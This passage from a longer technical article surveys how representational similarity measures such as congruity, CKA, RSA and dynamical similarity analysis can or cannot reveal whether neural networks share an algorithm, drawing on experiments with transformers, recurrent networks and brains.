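Their task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list first, and two look for repeated numbers, which they call counting. Here are the steps, with the list 3, 1, 2 as a short example:

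| Algorithm | Steps |
|---|---|
| Sorting 1 | Sort; subtract neighbours; check that the differences are equal (1, 1) |
| Sorting 2 | Sort in descending order; add each number's index, counting from 0; check that the results are equal (3, 3, 3) |
| Sorting 3 | Sort; pair the list with its reverse; add each pair; check that the sums are equal (4, 4, 4) |
| Sorting 4 | Sort; check that odd and even numbers alternate (1, 2, 3) |
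| Counting 1 | Check whether any two numbers are equal; add neighbouring elements; check that the sums are equal |
| Counting 2 | Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list; check whether any two counts are the same (2, 0, 1) |

Sun and Toneva translated each algorithm into a transformer, using a programming language designed for this purpose. They then trained 100 new transformers per algorithm to reproduce its intermediate steps as well as its answers. The new transformers had two to six layers and hidden states of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell from their outputs which algorithm each one used.

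A raw similarity score between two such networks is hard to interpret, because even networks with the same algorithm differ. Sun and Toneva's measure, congruity, compares the difference between two networks with the differences among networks that share an algorithm. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw two implementations of the first network's algorithm, A and A*, and two of the second's, B and B*.
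2. Run all four on the same inputs and record their hidden states.
3. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly a linear map turns one's hidden states into the other's. Do this in both directions and keep the larger error.
4. Record whether A is at least as close to A* as to B, and whether B is at least as close to B* as to A.
5. Repeat many times. If the answer is yes in a share p of the first comparisons and a share q of the second, congruity is 1 − |p + q − 1|.

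If both networks use the same algorithm, A* is no more likely than B to be the closer one, so p and q are both about 1/2 and congruity is about 1. If the algorithms differ enough that each network is always closer to its own partner, p and q are both 1 and congruity is 0.

Congruity was high between networks that shared an algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is the best evidence so far that similarity can separate algorithms, because the networks' algorithms were known and their sizes varied widely. The intermediate score of 0.43 is consistent with the sorting algorithms sharing their first step and differing afterwards.

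However, the test favoured the method because the training forced each network to follow the steps of a written program. A network that learns from examples alone may mix several procedures or store intermediate results less neatly.

The formula can also miss a clear difference between two algorithms, because it uses only the sum of p and q. Suppose the implementations of one algorithm are almost identical, while those of another are scattered around them in many directions. Members of the first group are always closer to each other than to the second group, so p is 1. Members of the second group are usually closer to the first group than to each other, so q is near 0. Congruity is then about 1 even though the two groups are easy to tell apart. Researchers can detect this case by looking at p and q separately.

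### Congruity in language models

Sun and Toneva next applied congruity to language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 solve this task with the same circuit. Curt Tigges and colleagues had found that Pythia models of all sizes share a different circuit.

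Nobody can write out every implementation of a real model's unknown algorithm, so Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model. They changed attention heads that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, replacing each head's output with its output for a similar sentence in which the names had swapped places. This should change the hidden states but not the algorithm.

On 200 sentences, average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 within one and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with the circuit studies, and Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study a small Pythia model in place of a large one. But models in the same family also share their training data and most of their design, which could make their hidden states similar even if their algorithms differ. Two pairs from different families also broke the pattern, with raised congruity for unclear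 reasons: the 160-million-parameter Pythia with medium GPT-2, and the 410-million-parameter Pythia with small GPT-2.

In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2, identifying parts of speech from examples in the prompt and predicting the next token in ordinary text. Congruity between the tasks was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for full stops, question marks, exclamation marks, closing brackets and closing quotation marks, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions. They take this to suggest that GPT-2 relies more on grammar to predict the end of a sentence or bracket. The comparison between types of token is more useful than the absolute values. The overall congruity of 0.48 is higher than the average among the four sorting algorithms, even though predicting text and naming parts of speech are presumably less alike than two ways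 of checking a sorted list.

### What the proofs assume

Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds that relate the distance between hidden states, d, to the distance between algorithms, D. They define D by comparing all the networks that implement each algorithm. It is the greatest distance from any implementation of one algorithm to the nearest implementation of the other. In simplified notation,

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

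D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

The two κ terms measure how much the implementations of each algorithm vary among themselves, and Δ limits how far the two networks' outputs differ. The other symbols come from the assumptions:

- A linear map can predict each network's output from any layer's hidden state, and the hidden state from the output, with an error below δ₁ for the first network and δ₂ for the second.
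- A change in a network's mechanism alters its hidden states by at most L times the size of the change.
- The distance between two implementations depends only on a fixed summary of their internal activity, which the hidden states determine to within ω.
- At least one implementation of the second algorithm satisfies the condition on linear prediction when the researcher reads its hidden states in the same way as the first network's.

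The linear prediction condition is very restrictive. A hidden state that holds a sorted list of ten numbers contains far more information than a yes-or-no output, so no function of that output could reconstruct it accurately. For such a network, δ must be large, which makes both bounds loose.

Another problem is that the lower bound can't show that two algorithms differ, however far apart the hidden states are. One of Sun and Toneva's own lemmas shows that, under these assumptions, d can't exceed δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, so the right-hand side of the bound is never above zero. The case for congruity therefore rests on the experiments.

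Congruity and CKA also discard most of the information about individual units. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that this information can help identify an algorithm, at least when a network must keep its activations non-negative and low. They give the example of two types of brain cell involved in navigation: place cells, which typically respond at one location, and grid cells, which typically respond at many regularly spaced ones. Despite this difference, plots of the main directions of each population's activity look very similar. Whittington and Dorrell concede that other population-level tests would distinguish the two types, such as observing how the activity changes in a new environment.

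### Networks with different geometry and similar dynamics

The scores discussed so far treat hidden states as a collection of points. In a recurrent network, the algorithm also depends on how each hidden state leads to the next. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, compared these two aspects in 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The networks spanned four designs, two activation functions and three sizes, and all those analysed had learned their task.

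In one task, a network receives three streams of occasional +1 and −1 pulses and has to remember the latest pulse in each, so there are eight possible memories. The researchers searched each network for fixed points, which are hidden states that change little or not at all from one step to the next when no pulse arrives. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one per memory, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them steered the network towards the correct corner after a pulse.

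Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew a graph of each network's fixed points. They nudged the hidden state away from a fixed point 100 times and recorded where it ended up, which gave the probabilities of moving between points. These graphs were very similar across designs, but similarity scores based on geometry grouped the networks by design and activation function. The main score was SVCCA, which applies CCA after discarding directions with little variance. CKA gave similar groupings.

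Comparing geometry was especially misleading on a task where networks had to add up one noisy signal and ignore another. Trained networks with different activation functions could be less similar to each other than to networks with random weights. The score evidently reflected the activation function more than what the networks had learned.

The agreement between the graphs is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it may seem, because the task determines much of the graph. Any network that remembers eight possibilities without further input needs at least eight lasting states. On the adding task, the networks used broadly the same strategy, but the plain recurrent networks stored the total along one direction while the more complex designs spread it over many. The graph method also requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers had to leave out up to a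 tenth of the networks on the memory task.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

Fixed points are laborious to find and compare. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which more directly compares the rules by which systems change state. Suppose one system halves its state at each step, giving 8, 4, 2, 1, and another takes the square root, giving 256, 16, 4, 2. Each number in the second sequence is 2 raised to the matching number in the first, so every step in one corresponds exactly to a step in the other. Yet linear CKA between the two sequences is only 0.87.

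DSA starts by recording how each network's hidden state changes over time. It then adds further measurements, such as earlier values of the state, so that a linear rule can approximate a nonlinear one. In the example, a suitable extra measurement for the second system would be the logarithm of its state, which halves at each step. Next, DSA fits a matrix A to each network that predicts the next set of measurements from the current one. Finally, as Ostrow and colleagues define it, the distance is

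d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. If both matrices are the single number 0.5, as in the halving example, the distance is 0. If one is 0.5 and the other 0.8, it is 0.3.

Researchers have since applied DSA widely. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) reports that it succeeded on recurrent networks. Because a network's hidden state changes partly in response to its inputs, *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a later version that separates the effects of the inputs from the system's own dynamics and compares each separately.

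*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) makes a more fundamental criticism, that DSA can report a large distance between systems with the same dynamics because it relies on rotations to align their matrices. The paper uses a strict definition of having the same dynamics, called conjugacy, meaning that a one-to-one relabelling turns every step of one system into a step of the other, as 2ˣ does in the halving example. Such a relabelling can stretch some parts of the space more than others, and then no rotation will align the matrices.

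Godara and colleagues tested this with ten simple systems of the form x → kx(1 − x), with k ranging from 2, where the system settles at one value, to 4, where it is chaotic. They computed the distances between all pairs, relabelled the states on one side of each comparison, and computed the distances again. Relabelling doesn't affect the dynamics, so the two sets of distances should match. As the relabelling grew stronger, the correlation between the two sets fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for the researchers' own method, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which allows only alignments that a relabelling of states could produce.

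Another test left the states unchanged but described the same systems with two different sets of measurements. The correlation was 0.67 for DSA and 0.98 for CSA. DSA also failed on measurements taken from earlier time steps, the input researchers normally give it.

DSA can also fail to distinguish systems that differ. Godara and colleagues give a mathematical example of two systems that shift endless sequences of symbols along by one place, one using two symbols and the other three. Their exact linear descriptions are equivalent in the sense DSA uses, but no relabelling can turn one system into the other, because the first has 2ⁿ sequences that repeat every n steps and the second has 3ⁿ.

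CSA isn't yet a practical replacement, because in each experiment the researchers gave it a family of possible relabellings that included the correct one. Nobody would know the correct relabelling for a trained network. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) proposes learning a smooth relabelling directly from the two systems' rules of change.

Conjugacy may also be too strict for questions about algorithms. Two parity networks could both follow the two-state parity machine exactly, but if one has 40 hidden states for "even" and the other has only one, they aren't conjugate, because their states can't be matched one-to-one.

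### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how networks learn modular addition, depending on how strictly they compare algorithms. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so with 12 numbers, 8 + 6 = 2. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used DSA to compare recurrent networks and reported a range of solutions, only some of which encoded numbers in the timing of an oscillation.

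The best-known account of how transformers do modular addition is the clock algorithm, which places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that some networks instead use the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions and uses its direction from the centre.

| Problem | Angles of the two numbers | Clock: sum of the angles | Pizza: direction of the midpoint |
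|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 30° and 30° | 60° | 30° |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 240° and 180° | 420°, which is the same as 60° | 210° |
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 0° and 180° | 180° | None, because the midpoint is the centre |

In the clock algorithm, every pair with the same answer leads to the same angle. In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint can lie in either of two opposite directions from the centre, such as 30° and 210° for the answer 2, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle. The pizza algorithm also works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at or near the centre. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers arranged in different orders. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention changed, and that they often ran several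 imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact version, a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, take their remainders, which are 2 and 0 for 8, and 0 and 2 for 6. Adding the remainders for each divisor gives 2 and 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2.

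This can't work exactly for the trained networks, because they add numbers modulo 59, which is prime. But their neurons form groups that respond at roughly regular intervals. In one group from a pizza network, the interval was 59/15, or about 3.93, so a neuron that responded strongly to one number also responded strongly to numbers four higher or lower. Such a group gives an approximate remainder after division by 4. Other groups have different intervals, and together they identify the answer. The 2025 paper reports the same pattern in a clock network.

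Both accounts can be correct. Clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm if we describe it as "find several approximate remainders and combine them", but different algorithms if the description includes how each group finds its remainder. This is similar to asking whether the two versions of Euclid's method are one algorithm.

A similarity score can't pick out the right algorithm by itself, because the researcher has to decide which differences to ignore before computing it. Sun and Toneva explain that congruity's level of comparison depends entirely on the changes used to produce the variants. If every variant of a clock network must still add angles, clocks and pizzas are separate groups, and congruity between them could be low. If variants only have to combine approximate remainders, the same group can contain both clocks and pizzas, and their difference counts as variation within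 one algorithm.

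## Why similar representations need not mean the same computation

Similarity scores can mislead because two networks that compute the same function by the same steps can have very different dissimilarity matrices, while networks that rely on different features of their inputs can have almost identical ones. This happens partly because a network's weights can usually change in many ways without affecting its outputs, and partly because training makes some features account for much more of the variance in the hidden states than others. The choice of inputs can also make the scores misleading, when the inputs are symmetric or when several of their properties vary together.

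### Spare freedom in the weights

It takes very little to reverse a score. Of the two exclusive-or networks, network 1 counts the ones in its input, and network 2 has a hidden unit for each of the two cases in which the bits differ. Suppose someone adds copies of network 2's units to network 1, makes them three times as active, and gives them output weights of 0. The new units can't affect the output, so the network still gets its answer by counting. But every squared distance grows by nine times the corresponding distance in network 2:

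| Pair | Network 1 | Network 1 with spare units | Count the ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00–01 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 00–10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 00–11 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 01–10 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 01–11 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| 10–11 | 2 | 11 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation with "count the ones" falls from 0.87 to −0.87, and the correlation with network 2 rises from −0.87 to 0.87. RSA now suggests that the network works like network 2, although it does not use the units the two networks share.

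Adding spare units is an example of a function-preserving change, meaning a change to the weights or hidden states that leaves every output as it was. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how much freedom such changes give. They started with two-layer linear networks, which compute

y = W₂W₁x

Here W₁ turns the input x into the hidden state, and W₂ turns the hidden state into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, someone can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because

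(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

but every hidden state h becomes Qh. If Q is a rotation or reflection, the distances between hidden states don't change. Most other choices of Q do change them.

For example, a network that adds two bits could store them in two hidden units and give both an output weight of 1. Multiplying the first unit's activation by ten and dividing its output weight by ten doesn't change the sum. But the squared distance between the hidden activations for 00 and 10 grows from 1 to 100, while the squared distance between those for 00 and 01 remains 1. A researcher using RSA would conclude that the layer stores little besides the first bit, although the output depends equally on both.

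Networks often have even more freedom than this, because inputs usually contain information that the task doesn't require. The hidden layer can carry that information in almost any form, as long as the output weights ignore it or cancel it.

Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network links items to their places in a hierarchy. They chose optimal weights that made a plot of the items' hidden states look like an elephant. The network's similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of the hidden states for every pair of inputs, was highly structured but did not reflect the hierarchy.

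They did something similar with a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to read handwritten digits. They adjusted its hidden states for 1,024 training images until the states together looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. This adjustment preserved only the labels, but the researchers could also disrupt the similarity matrix without changing any output, for example by adding units with output weights of 0.

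Conversely, networks with the same hidden states can compute different functions. Network 1's hidden layer gives exclusive-or with output weights of 1 and −2, "or" with weights of 1 and −1, and "and" with weights of 0 and 1. RSA on that layer would rate three networks that differ only in these output weights as identical.

### What limits the freedom

The elephant example is artificial, so it leaves open whether ordinary training uses this freedom. Braun and colleagues studied this by asking which networks tolerate noise. In the smallest case, the input, hidden state and output are single numbers, and the network should compute y = x. Its two weights can both be 1, or the first can be 10 and the second 0.1. The table shows how much a small error e, added in one place, changes the output when x = 1.

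| Where the error is added | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 10 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | e | e |
| First weight | e | 0.1e |
| Second weight | e | 10e |

Both networks pass an error in the input to the output unchanged, because the product of their two weights is 1. The effect of an error in one weight, however, depends on the other weight. If both weights have independent errors with variance v, the output error has a variance of about 2v in the first network and 100v in the second.

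The same applies to larger networks. Input noise increases the expected loss in proportion to the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁. This depends only on the function the network computes, so robustness to input noise places no limit on the elephants. Good performance on new data doesn't either, because predictions also depend only on W₂W₁. With suitably scaled noise in the weights, however, the expected loss grows with

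‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X is the table of training inputs and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the total squared activity of the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues proved that all optimal networks that minimise this quantity have the same similarity matrix, which the training data determine completely. Robustness to noise in the weights therefore forces the network to use a representation specific to the task.

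Spare units make a network more sensitive to noise in its weights. If every output weight in the modified exclusive-or network had independent noise of the same size, the expected squared error would be 25/7, or about 3.6, times that of the original, because the noise would let the spare units affect the output. In tests on digit-reading networks, versions with spare or rescaled units also lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the original trained networks. Versions with duplicated units were more robust because the noise partly averaged out.

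Ordinary training doesn't usually add noise to the weights, but it can have a similar effect. Many training procedures include weight decay, which penalises large weights, and gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights even without a penalty. Braun and colleagues' digit reader, trained from small initial weights, had a similarity matrix that reflected the digits before they reshaped it. So although the elephants show that a network's similarity matrix can be arbitrary, an ordinary trained network's is probably much less so. Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias of training rather than a general principle, and they warn against assuming that similar representations and similar functions go together unless there is a specific reason to.

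Their simulations show that RSA can be unreliable without such a reason. They let the weights of linear networks drift randomly among optimal solutions and used RSA to compare the networks. When the networks had few constraints, the correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The correlations were stable when the networks had task-specific representations, but they could still be less than perfect for networks computing the same function. This is because minimising the weights themselves produces a different similarity matrix from minimising the hidden activity and output weights.

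### Features with unequal shares of the variance

Trained networks are also biased in how they represent features. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 bits, each through its own output unit. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The remaining 27 bits were irrelevant. After training, the networks computed both features perfectly on new lists.

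The researchers then looked at the last hidden layer, from which the output step reads both features in the same way. They used linear regression to predict each unit's activation from a feature's value, and measured the feature's strength as the share of the layer's total variance that these predictions explained. In the example Lampinen and colleagues discuss in their 2025 paper, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

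RSA and CKA depend on distances or dot products, so features with more variance dominate the scores. Imagine a layer that holds only these two features, with ten times as much variance in the easy one. Its linear CKA with a layer that holds only the easy feature is

10 / √(10² + 1²) = 0.995

and its CKA with a layer that holds only the hard feature is 1/√101, or about 0.10. Someone who saw these scores would probably decide that the network had not learned the hard feature, which it reports perfectly.

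Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled networks trained with a perfectly reliable easy feature. Networks that had to rely on the hard feature were also less similar to each other than networks that could use the easy one.

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to recognise the shape, texture or colour of objects in images. Pairs of networks trained on texture had an average RSA score of 0.41, lower than the 0.62 for pairs with random weights. A network trained on one task was also more similar to an untrained network than to a network trained on another task. Networks trained on the same task were still much more similar than networks trained on different ones, so the scores are of some use. But a score of 0.6 can mean that two networks have learned the same thing or that neither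 has learned anything, so researchers need untrained networks as controls.

In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues describe a case where even the similarity ranking was wrong. Networks trained only on several hard features were less similar to other networks trained on the same features than to networks trained on easy features of the same input bits. If two runs store a hard feature in incompatible ways, the disagreement also looks like noise and lowers the noise ceiling, so a model could reach the ceiling without computing the hard feature.

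### Where the imbalance comes from

One cause is the order in which the networks learned the features. They learned the easy feature almost at once, and its share of the variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. When the researchers trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap between the two features' shares narrowed but didn't close.

Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann give the example of exclusive-or, which a network can compute in ways much like those of networks 1 and 2. These methods produce different patterns in the hidden layer, and a network may use a mixture of methods, so no single pattern accounts for much of the variance.

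To allow for this, the researchers gave a separate label to every pattern of the bits relevant to the hard feature and measured how much variance all the labels together explained. This total includes the variance from any function of those bits alone, however the network stores it. The gap was still large in networks that had learned both features at the same time, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. The two causes together therefore explain most of the imbalance, but the analysis requires knowing in advance which input bits are relevant.

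Lampinen and colleagues partly accept the objection that "bias" is the wrong word, since the easy feature is prominent in the network. The easy feature does affect the outputs, and the network trained on both features looks like the easy-only network because some of their computations are the same. They are criticizing the conclusions researchers draw, since features with little variance are easy to overlook. Friedman and colleagues' low-rank copies of transformers failed in a similar way, by dropping directions that had little variance but mattered on unfamiliar inputs.

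Giving every direction equal weight, as CCA does, would not fix the problem. The last hidden layer in these experiments feeds only two outputs, so at most two of its directions can affect them, and equal weighting would count the rest as much as the important ones. Lampinen and colleagues instead recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking which parts of it the known features explain. In their example, anyone who listed both outputs would soon notice that the easy feature can't explain the second.

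### Computing with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption, which Lampinen and colleagues use as an extreme case, allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version of one scheme, the secret key is an odd number, say 101. The code for a bit is the bit itself, plus a small even number, plus a multiple of 101. Two possible codes for the bit 1 are

1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714

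1 + 2 + 12 × 101 = 1,215

A number decodes to 1 if its remainder after division by 101 is odd, and to 0 if the remainder is even. Adding the two codes gives 1,929, which has a remainder of 10 and so decodes to 0, the exclusive-or of 1 and 1. Multiplying them gives 867,510, which has a remainder of 21 and so decodes to 1, the result of "1 AND 1".

Distances between the codes are almost meaningless. For example, 713 stands for 0, while 714 and 1,215 both stand for 1, yet 714 is much closer to 713 than to 1,215. A system that used such codes could follow a simple, systematic algorithm, but RSA would not detect it.

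Homomorphic encryption shows that a computation can be orderly even when its hidden states are not. There is no reason to think trained networks encrypt their hidden states. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may push networks towards simpler formats. Inferring an algorithm from representational similarity therefore requires an assumption about which formats training produces.

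### Symmetric inputs

Two networks can store the same information in the same kind of code, with no spare units and no difference in scale, and still have different similarity matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show this with a layer of four neurons. The input x is a point on a circle, and each neuron has a preferred direction wᵢ. Its activation is

hᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x)

which is 1 if the point lies exactly in the preferred direction and falls to 0 at 90 degrees away. The four preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can start at any angle φ. Here are the hidden states for two choices of φ:

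| Position of the input | Hidden state, φ = 0° | Hidden state, φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

For any φ from 0 up to 90 degrees, the similarity matrix for these inputs is

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | ρ | 0 | ρ |
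| 90° | ρ | 1 | ρ | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | ρ | 1 | ρ |
| 270° | ρ | 0 | ρ | 1 |

with ρ = sin φ cos φ. When φ is 0, ρ is 0 and the layer treats all four positions as equally different. When φ is 45 degrees, ρ is 0.5 and neighbouring positions are more similar than opposite ones. Linear CKA between the two versions is 0.82 on these inputs.

Yet both versions store the position perfectly. Multiplying each neuron's preferred direction by its activation and adding the results recovers it. With φ = 45° and an input at 0°, this gives (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (1, 0), the correct point.

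Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the two versions perform equally well on any task that respects the symmetry. In such a task, all positions on the circle are equally common, rotating the input rotates the correct answer by the same amount (or leaves it unchanged), and the loss doesn't depend on the absolute angle. Rotating all the preferred directions by φ, and the readout to match, shifts the network's errors φ degrees around the circle without changing their size. Since all positions are equally common, the average error stays the same.

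The similarity matrix would also stay the same if rotating the inputs always rotated or reflected the hidden states. The ReLU function prevents this here, because it sets each neuron to 0 for half of the circle.

Networks trained on the same task can settle on different angles. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of an image of a handwritten Japanese character. In each network, the hidden units came to prefer roughly evenly spaced rotations, but the starting angle differed between networks. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their starting angles grew (r = −0.91). The starting angle was not clearly related to how accurately a network reproduced the images (r = 0.03).

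This problem shrinks quickly as the number of neurons grows. If each neuron still responds to half of the circle and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the range over which φ can shift a normalised similarity is

(2/n) · tan(π/n)

This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for 16. But a large network doesn't guarantee a small effect, because the effect grows when each neuron responds to a narrower range of inputs. In some training runs with 15 neurons, the neurons also lined up in only four directions, or a penalty on activity silenced all but four of them.

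The difference between the two versions matters to someone studying individual neurons, because at φ = 0° each of the four positions has its own neuron, while at φ = 45° each position activates two. But the starting angle is irrelevant to which functions a network can support, so the lower score is misleading for that question. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth therefore don't call the difference a flaw in RSA. They also note that the argument fails if the task favours certain angles, as when upright images have a special meaning.

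### Inputs whose properties vary together

Scores can also be too high. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues begin with two simple systems whose inputs are points on a plane. In the first, the similarity of two internal states depends on the distance between the inputs. In the second, it depends on the angle between them, as seen from the origin. The researchers tested both systems on two datasets, each with two clusters of 50 points:

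| Dataset | Centres of the clusters | Distance between centres | Angle between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 76° |
| B | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 0° |

In dataset A, points in different clusters differ in both distance and angle. Both systems separate the clusters, and their similarity matrices are highly correlated. In dataset B, the cluster centres lie in the same direction from the origin, so only the first system separates the clusters and the correlation is low. Dujmović and colleagues call the false match in dataset A a mimic effect and the score's dependence on the dataset a modulation effect.

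They then produced a mimic effect in image-recognition networks. They trained one network normally on photographs from ten categories. For a second network, they added a single coloured pixel to every photograph, whose position indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the distances between categories in the first network's hidden states.

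The second network learned to use only the pixel. It classified photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and no better than chance when it was absent. On photographs with the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the researchers chose pixel positions whose distances were unrelated or negatively related to the normal network's.

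Two further experiments compared such networks with recordings from brains:

| Compared with | Giveaway mark | How the researchers placed the marks | RSA score on marked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network, 10 categories | 1 pixel | To match the network's distances | Close to the ceiling |
| Monkey visual cortex, 8 categories | 5 × 5 pixel patch | To match the brain's distances | Same as a normally trained network |
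| Human visual cortex, 6 categories | 1 pixel | By type of object, without using the brain data | Same as a normally trained network |

An obvious objection to the first two experiments is that no real dataset would have marks placed to imitate a particular brain. Dujmović and colleagues addressed this in a third experiment, where they only put the marks for related categories near each other, for example keeping those for animate objects away from those for inanimate ones. Real properties may well be organised this way, since dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, and probably in colour and texture. A system that uses shape and one that uses texture could then have similar matrices. When the researchers placed the six pixels at random, the score fell significantly.

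These experiments show that a network can match a brain's dissimilarity matrix while using only one pixel of each image. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that anything like this explains the published matches between ordinary networks and brains. To show that, someone would have to find which of the countless properties of natural photographs is responsible for those matches.

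But photographs without marks easily exposed the false matches, because the pixel networks scored low on them in all three experiments. A 2024 follow-up, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, therefore calls for studies that manipulate images so that their properties are no longer correlated. A researcher who suspects that texture explains a match could test images that have the shape of one object and the texture of another. Natural images worked better in Han and colleagues' tests, but artificial images may be better for ruling out a specific rival explanation because the researcher controls what varies.

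### Whether RSA can support claims about mechanism

Some of the disagreement about RSA is over what "representation" means. Dujmović and colleagues distinguish two philosophical positions. Externalists hold that what an internal state represents depends on how it relates to things in the world. On this view, the pixel network represents the position of a pixel and the normal network represents features of objects, whatever their RSA score. Holists hold that a state gets its meaning from how it relates to the system's other states. In the words of the cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman, "representation is representation of similarities". A holist can say that two systems with the same dissimilarity matrix have the same representations by definition.

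If holism is right, matching RSA results are enough to show that two systems have similar representations, but not that they use the same algorithm. Someone who asks how a visual system recognises objects usually wants to know whether it uses shape, texture or something else, and matching matrices don't settle this. The modulation effect also complicates holism, because the pixel network and the normal network would have the same representations on marked photographs and different ones on unmarked photographs. A holist would therefore have to specify the inputs in every claim of similarity.

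A more modest defence of RSA is that distances between hidden states limit what later steps can easily read from them. For example, if two inputs have the same hidden state, no later step can treat them differently. This is a good reason to study the distances, whatever features of the input produced them. But it concerns the information available at one layer, and a claim about mechanism must also cover how the network produced that information and whether later steps use it. Some philosophers of science therefore argue that RSA and linear prediction can't establish that a network and a brain share a mechanism, and that researchers also need to compare the effects of interventions.

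Dujmović and colleagues still think RSA works well when each matrix comes from an explicit hypothesis, such as "the layer stores the brightness of the image". The researcher then knows what each matrix stands for and can choose inputs that distinguish the hypotheses. They object to comparing two complex systems directly, because a match could then come from any of a huge number of shared properties. Even with explicit hypotheses, RSA can mislead, as in the exclusive-or example, where the spare units made a correct hypothesis look wrong.

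A defender of RSA could reply that these counterexamples are artificial and that trained networks and brains often have similar representations, which would be a strange coincidence if the arrangement of hidden states were arbitrary. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for this similarity. The more encouraging one for RSA is that learning systems face common constraints, such as having to compute efficiently, which lead them to similar solutions. Braun and colleagues' result on weight noise describes one such constraint. The other is that the systems agree mainly on the easiest features, which dominate the similarity scores, and may differ in everything else.

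Research on easy and hard features suggests that a high similarity score between two normally trained networks is fairly good evidence that they share some prominent features, but poor evidence that they share the rest of their computation. A low score means little without a baseline like the one in Sun and Toneva's congruity.

### Measures tied to decisions and to small changes in the input

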